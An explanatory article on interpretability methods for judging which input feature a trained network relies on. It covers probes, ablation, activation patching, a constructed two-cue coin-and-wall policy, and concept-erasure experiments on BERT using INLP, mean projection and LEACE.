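# Whether the feature a trained network relies on is well defined and measurable

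## What it means to say that a network relies on a feature

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, measures its errors or rewards, and adjusts each parameter slightly to improve the result. The builders choose the examples and the measure of success, but they do not choose which properties of the input the trained network will respond to, and often do not know what they are. An image classifier that labels elephants correctly may respond to the animal's outline or to the texture of its hide. A game-playing agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end may be following the coin or just moving right.

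In such cases, researchers try to determine which feature a network relies on. A feature is a property of the input or the situation, such as a word's part of speech, an object's shape or the position of a coin. A feature that predicts the right answer or action during training is a cue, whether or not the designers intended it as one. When several cues predict the same answer, networks that respond to different cues can look identical until someone tests them on inputs where the cues predict different answers.

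A network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Its parameters stay fixed after training, while its activations depend on the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the parameters as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step until it produces an output. A language model outputs a score for each possible next word, a classifier outputs a score for each label, and an agent outputs an action. An agent's policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions.

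### Decodable, used and selected

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. The network turned out to depend strongly on surgical ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous.

Saying that the network "picked up on" the ink could mean several things. The ink may be decodable, meaning that an observer who saw only the activations could tell whether the photograph contained ink. The network may rely on the ink, meaning that its diagnosis would change if the ink were absent. Or training may have selected for sensitivity to ink, meaning that the parameters became sensitive to it because it predicted the right label.

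A feature can be decodable without affecting the network's answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small constructed example. The right label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network always gives label 0 a score of 0. It gives label 1 a score of −2 when the right label is 0, and −1 when the right label is 1. The network answers with the highest-scoring label, so it always answers 0, even though the right label can be determined with certainty from label 1's score. Something similar happens in real systems. One finding collected in *What do your logits know?* (2026) is that probes can recover the correct answer from a language model's activations when the model's own answer is made up.

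A network may also rely on a feature that training did not select, meaning one that never improved the network's results in training. This can happen because of where the network's parameters started, or because the feature always accompanied another that did help.

It is often unclear which of these claims a paper on the inner workings of networks is making. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Researchers may use a verb like "encodes" to mean only that a probe detected a feature, but many readers will take it to mean that the network computes with that feature. Joshi and colleagues attribute this problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

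Philosophers have made the same distinction. Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the system uses the pattern's information about that property to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the definition makes every attribution of a representation less general. That restriction seems unavoidable for reliance, since a network can depend on a feature in one task, or on one kind of input, and not use it in another.

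### Probes, ablations, patches and changed inputs

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a feature from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The feature is decodable if the probe's accuracy beats a suitable baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using as a baseline the accuracy that the same probe reaches after training on random labels, because a powerful enough probe can fit almost anything.

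A simple probe does not necessarily reveal features that the network uses. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records an assumption from earlier work that a linear probe does this, while a more complex probe might infer features that the network does not use. A simple probe may not even be reading the intended feature. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe that scores well on grammatical category may be picking up the identity of the word, which usually determines the category.

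To get evidence that a network relies on a feature, a researcher has to intervene on the network. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input, and observes how the output changes. In erasure, the researcher targets a feature instead of a component, editing the activations so that a probe can no longer detect the feature in them. If a linear probe has found the feature along a direction w, scaled to length 1, the basic edit replaces the activations z with z − (z·w)w, which leaves nothing along w.

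Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, combined probes with this edit. They studied a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by revising an internal state over up to 16 rounds. Linear probes on the state detected whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule with about 88 percent accuracy, and whether a maze path validly joined start to goal with 92 to 96 percent accuracy. Removing the probes' directions did little damage, about the same as removing random directions. The state itself mattered, since zeroing its main part in every round cut the share of correct Sudoku cells by about 19 percentage points.

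This network may still use information about rule violations. Barez and colleagues warn that behaviour can survive an erasure because the network carries the same information elsewhere or reaches the same output by another route. Rodrigues and Kang lean towards an explanation of that kind, in which the computation is spread over many directions. A large effect can also mislead, because setting activations to zero can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats ablation as evidence that a component is necessary only under the conditions tested.

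Activation patching makes a narrower change by replacing an activation on one input with its value on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one chosen activation overwritten by the saved one and checks whether the scores move from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are English statements about the location of a landmark, so any movement comes from the difference between the landmarks. The same procedure would locate where the model represents the language if the saved activations came from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence. The choice of the second input therefore determines which feature the experiment tests, and any other difference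 between the two inputs also affects the result.

The most direct test of reliance is to change the feature in the input, for instance by removing the ink from a photograph, and compare the two outputs while leaving the network itself unchanged. This doesn't show where in the network the dependence arises, but for many purposes that information isn't needed.

None of these experiments changes how the network was trained. Barez and colleagues say that the strongest evidence about the effects of training data would come from controlled changes to the data, which researchers seldom make at realistic scale because of the cost. They cite one exception, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three language models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered text and showed that filtering could remove knowledge related to biological hazards. The matching experiment for the skin classifier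 would be to retrain it on photographs in which ink appears equally often around harmless and cancerous lesions. If the new network no longer responded to ink, the first one probably did so because of the correlation between ink and diagnosis in its training photographs.

### Had the feature been different

All tests of reliance are based on a counterfactual. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 definition, under which an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Correspondingly, a network's output depends on a feature if changing the feature while keeping everything else the same would change the output. If the output is f(a, g), where a is the value of the feature and g is everything else about the input, then the output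 depends on the feature at that input if f(a′, g) differs from f(a, g) for some other value a′.

The same idea applies to parts of the network. To measure a component's indirect effect, Mueller and colleagues choose a number that describes the output, such as the probability of a certain word. They take its value on a normal run and subtract its value when they force the component to a different setting.

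A network is in one respect easier to study than a patient or an economy, because anyone with access to it can run the same input twice with a single activation changed, while nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Joshi and colleagues maintain that anyone who claims that something was necessary on a particular input must still state what is held fixed. For a single component, the network's computation determines this, since everything earlier stays as it was and everything later responds to the change. Nothing comparable exists for a feature. "Ink" and "part of speech" belong to a human description of the input, so a person has to decide which pixels or activations count as the feature.

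With the ink that decision is easy, because a photograph of the same skin without ink is an ordinary photograph. It is harder when features tend to occur together. Mueller and colleagues mention a language model that refuses a request. The refusal might depend on the request's toxicity, or on something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. To find out which, a researcher needs toxic requests without the mention and harmless requests with it. Using sentiment and topic as their example, Joshi and colleagues point out that if two features always change together in the available text, no analysis of that text will separate them.

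Some pairs of features cannot vary independently, even in principle. A word's length cannot change while the word stays the same, so if a is the length and g includes the word's identity, no input corresponds to f(a′, g). A researcher could still edit the activations until a probe's output indicated a different length. But the network would then be in a state that no possible word produces, and its behaviour there might be a poor guide to how it handles real words.

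### Two sources of ambiguity

Many different functions can fit the same training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks that do about equally well on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. They introduce the idea with a model of an epidemic in which two quantities are unknown, the rate β at which infected people transmit the disease and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. In the early weeks the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with an infectious period of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days, so the early curves are the same. But under the standard equations, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak of the first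 epidemic and under 5 percent at the peak of the second.

The same thing happened with trained networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters, among other things. All of them scored close to 75.9 percent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images.

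A second experiment in that work tested how much 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, relied on gender when trained to score how similar two sentences are. For a range of professions, it compared how similar the models rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The models agreed about equally well with human similarity judgements (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but the correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds. Since all the models had the same training texts, the texts alone cannot explain why some relied on gender more than others.

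D'Amour and colleagues treat the ink case separately because the training data favoured one cue, whereas in the BERT experiment chance determined which cue the network used. The ink marks may have carried information from the doctors' examinations that the rest of the photograph lacked. If so, a network had to use the marks to get the best possible score on such photographs.

Underspecification is uncertainty about which function training will produce. Even after training has fixed the function, extensive testing may not settle what it relies on. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with circuits small enough to be fully understood. Suppose a component C switches on if A or B is on, and a researcher compares a run in which both are on with a run in which both are off. Copying A's "off" value into the run with both on changes nothing, because B keeps C on, so A looks unnecessary. Copying A's "on"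 value into the run with both off switches C on, so A looks sufficient. If C instead requires both A and B, the first copy switches C off and the second has no effect, so A looks necessary but not sufficient.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simple class of networks. The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between the two inputs, whereas the effect of ablating it depends on the size of its activation on one of them. Without further assumptions, neither quantity limits the other. If several components each carry enough of the signal to change the output alone, patching any one of them succeeds, but ablating any one has no effect.

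Whether there is a fact about which feature a network uses is a separate question from whether an experiment can find it. A network trained on two inseparable cues may respond to only one of them, even though nobody can construct the input that would reveal which. In the circuit where either A or B is enough, we can run every experiment and already know every result, but it is still unclear whether to say that C relies on A.

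## A two-cue policy on which the tests disagree

A small constructed policy shows how the standard tests can give different answers even when every detail of the policy is known. An agent stands in a corridor with a coin at one end. Cue C is the direction of the coin, +1 for right and −1 for left. Cue W is the direction of the nearest wall, coded the same way. In every training level the coin lies against the nearest wall, so C and W always agree, and both point right in half the levels. The agent earns a reward for moving towards the coin.

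The trained policy computes the score 0.4C + 0.6W. It moves right if the score is positive and left otherwise. In training the score is always +1 or −1, and the agent always reaches the coin.

Many other weights would have given the same actions on every training level. With weights a and b, the score in training is aC + bW, which equals (a + b)C because W equals C. The score therefore has the same sign as C whenever a + b is positive. This holds for weights of (0.9, 0.1), (0, 1) and even (−1, 2), where the coin counts against moving towards it. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built similar image datasets, in which several cues each determined the label. They proved that the solutions to such a dataset include both networks that classify by colour and networks that classify by shape.

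This makes it hard to rank cues by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when cues are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. If one training run puts more weight on the coin and another puts more on the wall, a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the two policies. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. The theorem is about what training will produce, but the tests below all examine the same policy, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

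### Removing a cue

Suppose the policy's activations are the two terms 0.4C and 0.6W. A probe can read both cues from them with 100 percent accuracy. On training levels, the coin's direction always matches the wall's, so the probe could even read the coin's direction from the wall's term. Erasing the coin's direction from the activations on these levels would also erase the wall's direction.

The first removal test replaces a cue with its average value, which is 0 because the levels are balanced. Without the coin the score is 0.6W, and without the wall it is 0.4C. Both scores have the correct sign on every level, so accuracy stays at 100 percent and neither cue seems necessary. Setting both cues to 0 makes the score 0 on every level, so the agent always goes left, which is correct half the time. Each cue is enough on its own, like A and B in the circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.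 Mueller (2024) calls this overdetermination in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*.

The result depends on how the levels are balanced between left and right. Suppose that the coin and the wall were on the right in nine levels out of ten. Replacing W with its average, 0.8, would then give a score of 0.4C + 0.48. That is positive wherever the coin is, so the agent would always go right and accuracy would fall to 90 percent. Setting W to 0 would still leave accuracy at 100 percent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a network. In the original example, it equals the average of W only because the levels are balanced.

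The second removal test replaces a cue with its value from another level, chosen at random. If C is randomised, the score is 0.6W plus or minus 0.4, which always has the same sign as W, so accuracy stays at 100 percent. If W is randomised, the score takes the sign of the random value, so the agent goes the wrong way on half of the levels and accuracy falls to 50 percent. This happens even though the coin's direction is still available and was enough when W was set to 0.

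### Average values or random values

Researchers disagree about which kind of removal to use. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well a network could perform without a component. They distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can do damage: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or enters a state that did not occur in training. To minimize spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage.

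Replacing the wall cue with any constant between −2/3 and 2/3 leaves accuracy at 100 percent, because 0.6 times the constant is then too small to outweigh the coin's 0.4. By this standard the policy does not need the wall, and the whole 50-percentage-point loss under random values comes from spoofing. The same effect can be large in real networks. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences that required it to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the best constant did 33 percent as much damage as the average value and about 18 percent as much as random values.

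The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a Redwood Research method for testing explanations of a network, argues for setting a module to random values rather than to its average. Its example is a network with three modules that was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The network normally computes its answer from modules M1 and M2, but if M2 is switched off it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Setting M2 to its average makes M2 look irrelevant, but giving M2 random values makes performance much worse, which shows that the network was using M2.

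The two sides agree on what would happen in both examples. Average-value removal shows whether the network could work without a component, and random-value removal shows whether the component's current value affects the output. Reliance means that the output changes when the feature changes, so random-value removal comes closer to testing it. It switches the wall from one real direction to the other, whereas average-value removal sets W to 0, which matches no training level.

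Random values also create cases that never occurred in training, because half of the time they put the coin on one side and the wall on the other. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) objects to shuffling correlated features for this reason. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes an alternative, which is to shuffle a cue only among cases where the other cue has the same value. But in levels with the wall on the right, the coin is always on the right too, so this shuffle changes nothing and accuracy stays at 100 percent for both cues, whatever the weights are.

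The two kinds of removal disagree here only because the agent turns its score into a choice between two actions. Consider a level where both cues point right and the score is 1. Setting C to 0 lowers the score to 0.6. Randomising C gives a score of 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half, which also averages 0.6. Removing the wall cue by either method gives an average of 0.4. A researcher who measured the score instead of the action would find that both cues contribute and that each cue's average effect is the same under either method. Mueller expects contributions to add up like this in many neural networks, which would make each contribution easier to detect.

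### Conflicts and shares of the score

A cue-conflict test puts the coin and the wall on opposite sides. With the coin on the right and the wall on the left, the score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the agent goes left. With the positions swapped, the score is 0.2 and it goes right. The agent goes towards the wall in both cases. Activation patching gives the same result, because copying the wall's term from a level of the opposite kind produces these same scores.

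Scimeca and colleagues use a version of this test that covers every combination of cues. They compare a network's answers with each cue and take 100 percent agreement with a cue to mean that the network's predictions depend on that cue alone. The two-cue policy agrees with the wall on all four combinations and with the coin on two, so by this measure it relies only on the wall, even though the coin supplies 40 percent of its score in training.

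When the researchers trained three types of network on pictures of simple shapes, colour scored close to 100 percent for all three. On photographs of faces, none of the three labelled cues (age, gender and ethnicity) fully explained the networks' answers, and the researchers suspected that the networks were using an unlabelled cue. A conflict test can only compare the cues that its designer thought to vary.

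The same gap between weight and influence arises in voting law. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) measures a voter's power by the fraction of voting combinations in which that voter could change the outcome by switching sides. If the coin is a voter with 0.4 of the votes and the wall is a voter with 0.6, the wall can change the outcome in all four combinations and the coin in none. In a decision that Banzhaf quotes on weighted voting in county boards, where some members cast more votes than others, New York's highest court held that a legislator's power is the ability to affect whether a measure passes, not the fraction of votes cast.

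The size of the score gives a less one-sided answer. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. If learning one feature reveals nothing about the others, a feature's Shapley value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from its average. When both cues are +1, the coin gets 0.4 and the wall gets 0.6.

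A second version lets each feature carry information about the others. Learning that the coin is on the right then reveals that the wall is too, so the expected score jumps from 0 to 1 and the wall adds nothing afterwards. If the wall's position is learned first, the wall gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders splits the credit equally, and would do so even if the coin's weight were 0. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model that predicted deaths within five years. The model did not use body mass index, but the second version still gave it credit because it was correlated with features the model did use.

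They recommend the first version for explaining a model's decision, such as why someone was refused a loan, and the second for learning about the world, such as which genes affect a patient's response to a drug. On that advice, the 40 to 60 split is the one that describes the policy, but it is one of several measures. *Feature Importance* (2023) discusses another, which is how much worse predictions would get without a feature if the features were independent. For a linear model this is the square of the weight, so the coin would get 0.16 and the wall 0.36, or about 31 to 69.

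Some measures describe only the training levels and would be the same whatever the policy's weights. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines a feature's marginal importance as the improvement it brings on its own, and its conditional importance as the improvement it brings once everything else is known. In the training levels, knowing either cue raises the best possible accuracy from 50 to 100 percent, so each cue has a marginal importance of 50 points and a conditional importance of 0. Retraining the agent without one of the cues would also give an importance of 0. As *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) observes, two perfectly correlated features both look unimportant in such an experiment, however useful they are.

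The table below gives the results for the policy itself.

| Test | Coin (C) | Wall (W) | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 100% probe accuracy | 100% probe accuracy | Can an observer read the cue from the activations? |
| Set one cue to its average, 0 | 100% correct actions | 100% correct actions | Can the agent manage without this cue? |
| Set both cues to 0 | 50% correct actions (joint test) | 50% correct actions (joint test) | Does the agent have anything else to go on? |
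| Replace one cue with random values | 100% correct actions | 50% correct actions | Do false values of this cue mislead the agent? |
| Cue conflict | Followed in 0% of cases | Followed in 100% of cases | Which cue decides the action when they disagree? |
| Share of the score | 40% | 60% | How much does each cue add to the score in training? |

### Policies that use a single cue

The removal tests agree when a policy gives all its weight to one cue. With weights (1, 0), setting the coin to 0 makes the score 0, and randomising it sends the agent the wrong way half the time, so accuracy is 50 percent in both cases. Making either change to the wall has no effect. With weights (0, 1), the results for the coin and the wall are swapped.

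| Weights (coin, wall) | Coin set to 0 | Wall set to 0 | Coin randomised | Wall randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

For the two single-cue policies, the conflict test and the shares of the score agree with the removal tests, so it is safe to say that one relies on the coin and the other on the wall. Probes still can't show which cue a policy relies on, because on training levels both cues can be read from the activations of all three policies.

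The mixed policy differs from the wall-only policy in just one column, where the wall is set to 0. When both weights are positive, the effects on the agent's actions show which weight is larger but not by how much. Weights of (0.01, 0.99) would give the same row as (0.4, 0.6), because the agent goes right whether the score is 0.01 or 0.4.

### Whether the question has one answer

The mixed policy is fully known, and every number in its row can be calculated with one line of arithmetic. Yet "Which cue does it track?" has several correct answers until someone specifies an intervention and a set of inputs. The agent follows the wall if the wall moves and the coin stays where it is, but goes to the coin if the wall's signal disappears. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring feature importance, accordingly defines importance as reliance under a particular intervention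 scheme.

The same issue affects work on real language models. To test whether a small set of components, called a circuit, performs a task, researchers often ablate everything else and check how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that a known circuit scored systematically lower when random values replaced the other components than when averages did. The paper suggests that the choice of ablation changes the task the circuit has to perform.

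One could reply that the weights are the complete answer and that asking which single cue the agent relies on is a badly posed question. Someone who knows that the score is 0.4C + 0.6W can predict what the agent will do for any values of C and W, and learns nothing more from being told that it "really" tracks the wall. On this view the tests don't conflict, because they measure different consequences of one formula. They seem to conflict only if we expect a sum of two terms to depend on just one of them.

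This is right about prediction, but it doesn't settle what the agent relies on, because different weights can give the same actions. When each cue is +1 or −1, the weights (0.4, 0.6) and (0, 1) always give the same action. If a policy is a rule from situations to actions, these are the same policy, and it depends on the wall alone. The coin's 0.4 is then a detail of how the agent computes its action. It affects behaviour only if some levels have no wall, so that W can be 0, and we can't learn from the weights whether the agent will ever meet such a level.

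The reply is also less useful for large networks. A language model's parameters completely determine its output too, but nobody can work out its behaviour by reading billions of numbers, so researchers need shorter descriptions that hold in the situations they care about. Such a description can include more than one cue. For example, "it goes towards the wall if there is one, and otherwise towards the coin" is a short and exactly correct description of the two-cue policy.

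## Grammatical information in BERT and what happens when it is erased

Researchers have tested whether a language model relies on grammar by looking for grammatical information in its activations, erasing it, and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting words. Much of this work used BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words in sentences. The version they studied computes its activations in 12 successive stages, called layers. A linear probe on the last layer can identify a word's part of speech with about 92 percent accuracy.

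### Why probes were not enough

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of this kind of accuracy comes from the network and how much from the probe. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same list of 45 parts of speech and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well on this "control task" only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

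On the first layer of ELMo, another early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Comparing scores on real and random tags could also change a conclusion about the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to recognise there.

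Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has a single tag in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, unlike in the task it is meant to match. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that accuracy on random tags also depends on the network. A probe with a hidden layer predicted random tags with 69.6 percent accuracy from GPT-2's activations and 45.7 percent from those of an untrained copy. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the network represents word identity well, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

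Researchers still use adapted forms of the method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies one to the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe in this setting might succeed merely by detecting an activation's position in the chain of reasoning, so one of the paper's controls removes that shortcut by shuffling the labels among activations from the same position.

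Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense could not help with the task because it never varied. Yet probes could tell past from present tense in the networks' activations with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes did about equally well, at 80 to 83 percent, on networks trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses.

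Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 percent, still above chance. In a simpler test, they trained a network to compare the first letters of two strings and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

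### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Amnesic Probing* that if BERT uses a feature to predict words, erasing that feature should make its predictions worse. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature from BERT's activations.
2. Remove every direction that the probe's weights respond to. This projects the activations onto the probe's null space, the set of activations that those weights turn into zero.
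3. Train a new probe on what is left and project again. Stop when a new probe scores within one percentage point of always guessing the commonest label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the edited activations, and compare its accuracy with the original.

The first three steps are called iterative null-space projection, or INLP. It needs many rounds because a network can carry the same information along many directions, and each probe finds only some of them. Each round removes as many directions as the feature has labels. For a coarse division into 12 parts of speech, INLP took 22 rounds and removed 264 directions from activations with 768 dimensions.

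Removing that many directions could damage any network, whatever information they contained, so Elazar and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions. In the second, they gave BERT the correct label back after the erasure, as 32 extra numbers attached to each word's activations, and retrained the output stage. If accuracy recovers, the missing label alone can explain the loss. They call this second test a selectivity control, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure.

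In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94 percent. The table shows the results of editing the last layer. A dependency label is a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object, and an entity label marks names of people, places and so on.

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
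|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00% | 11.44% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50% | 13.22% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34% | 31.76% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Entity label | 93.53% | 86.09% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 59.25% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 58.51% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |

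Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it cut word accuracy from 94.12 to 61.92 percent, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by less than five points. Giving the labels back raised accuracy to 97.26 percent. Adding labels and retraining also raised the unedited network's accuracy by three or four points, so the recovery is about as complete as it could be.

The errors also look like errors of grammar. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers hid the word, so BERT had to guess it from the context. Erasing part of speech then lowered its accuracy from 82 to 17 percent on determiners (words like "the") and from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Knowing the part of speech narrows the choice to a handful of words for a conjunction,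 but leaves thousands of candidates for a noun.

A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, yet erasing this feature barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which rose by 0.2 points. BERT's output stage evidently doesn't need this information from the last layer. Across the six features, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy on a feature and the effect of erasing it, though six features are too few to rule out a correlation.

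Erasing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87 points, the most of any feature. But INLP removed 738 directions to erase them, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points, so the drop is much weaker evidence that BERT relies on these labels than its size suggests. With the word hidden, erasure and random removal gave the same accuracy, 4.67 percent. In the main experiment, restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 74 percent, so INLP must have destroyed other information as well.

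### Erasing with fewer directions

Two later methods remove far less. Mean projection averages the activations of words with a given label, subtracts the average for all other words, and removes the direction of the difference. It does this once per label, so it removes 12 directions for the 12 parts of speech.

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that an eraser prevents every linear probe from beating a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, if and only if it makes the average activations the same for every label. Many edits satisfy this condition. Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), is the linear one that moves the activations the smallest average squared distance.

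An example from the LEACE paper shows how the method preserves information. Let A and Z be independent and each equal to +1 or −1, and let a network have two activations, A and A + Z. Setting the second activation to zero would erase Z, but it would move the activations by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second activation with A, which also contains no information about Z and moves the activations by an average squared distance of only 1. LEACE keeps whatever part of an activation it can reconstruct from information unrelated to the erased feature.

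Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Each cell below gives BERT's word accuracy after erasure, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Feature | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74% / 4.67% | 79.49% / 93.98% | 86.82% / 93.71% |
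| Fine part of speech | 14.60% / 4.86% | 65.39% / 93.85% | 70.96% / 94.01% |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95% / 90.21% | 86.87% / 94.05% | 90.18% / 93.95% |

With the newer methods, random removal does almost no harm, so the control now isolates the effect of the feature. All three features matter, including dependency labels, for which the original experiment had given little evidence. But the effects are much smaller than in that experiment. Erasing coarse part of speech with LEACE lowers performance by 4 points instead of 32, and erasing dependency labels lowers it by 7 instead of 87. The order also changes, with fine part of speech now mattering most.

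The repeat also failed to reproduce one of the original findings. For fine-grained part of speech, INLP needed more rounds than before, and random removal did more damage than erasure. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this to random factors in INLP, such as the starting weights of its probes. Their table comes from a single run, though they report similar results in other runs. They did not test phrase starts and ends, which gave the most striking negative result, because the original data were unavailable, so nobody has checked that result with the better methods.

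INLP overstates BERT's reliance on a feature when it also destroys unrelated information. LEACE preserves as much other information as it can, but the smaller drop in performance is not necessarily a more accurate measure of reliance, because some of the preserved information may be correlated with the erased feature and help BERT compensate.

### Erasing one of two correlated cues

Correlated features cause a deeper problem. If the coin in the two-cue policy's corridor is instead on the same side as the nearest wall in 90 percent of levels, the coin's direction C and the wall's direction W have a correlation of 0.8.

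Suppose first that the network's activations are the pair (C, W), and that a researcher uses LEACE to erase W. Since W is itself one of the activations, LEACE subtracts from each activation the part that a linear formula can predict from W. The best prediction of C is 0.8W, and the best prediction of W is W, which leaves

(C − 0.8W, 0).

The erasure is complete in LEACE's sense. When the wall is on the right, C averages 0.8, so C − 0.8W averages 0. The difference also averages 0 when the wall is on the left.

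A policy that follows the coin reads the first number. This number is 0.2 or 1.8 when the coin is on the right and −0.2 or −1.8 when it is on the left, so the sign is always correct and the agent still reaches the coin every time. A policy that follows the wall reads the second number, which is now always 0, so its choices are no better than chance. Here the erasure test gives the right answer for both policies.

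Suppose that the network represents only C. A linear eraser can only multiply C by some number p and add a constant. The covariance of pC with W is 0.8p, which is zero only if p is zero, so any linear eraser that removes W must also destroy C. The coin-following agent's performance drops from 100 percent to chance, and the researcher concludes that the agent relied on the wall, even though it never represented the wall separately.

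| Activations | Policy | Accuracy before erasing W | Accuracy after erasing W with LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and W | Follows the coin | 100% | 100% |
| C and W | Follows the wall | 90% | 50% |
| C and W | 0.4C + 0.6W | 90% | 100% |
| C only | Follows the coin | 100% | 50% |

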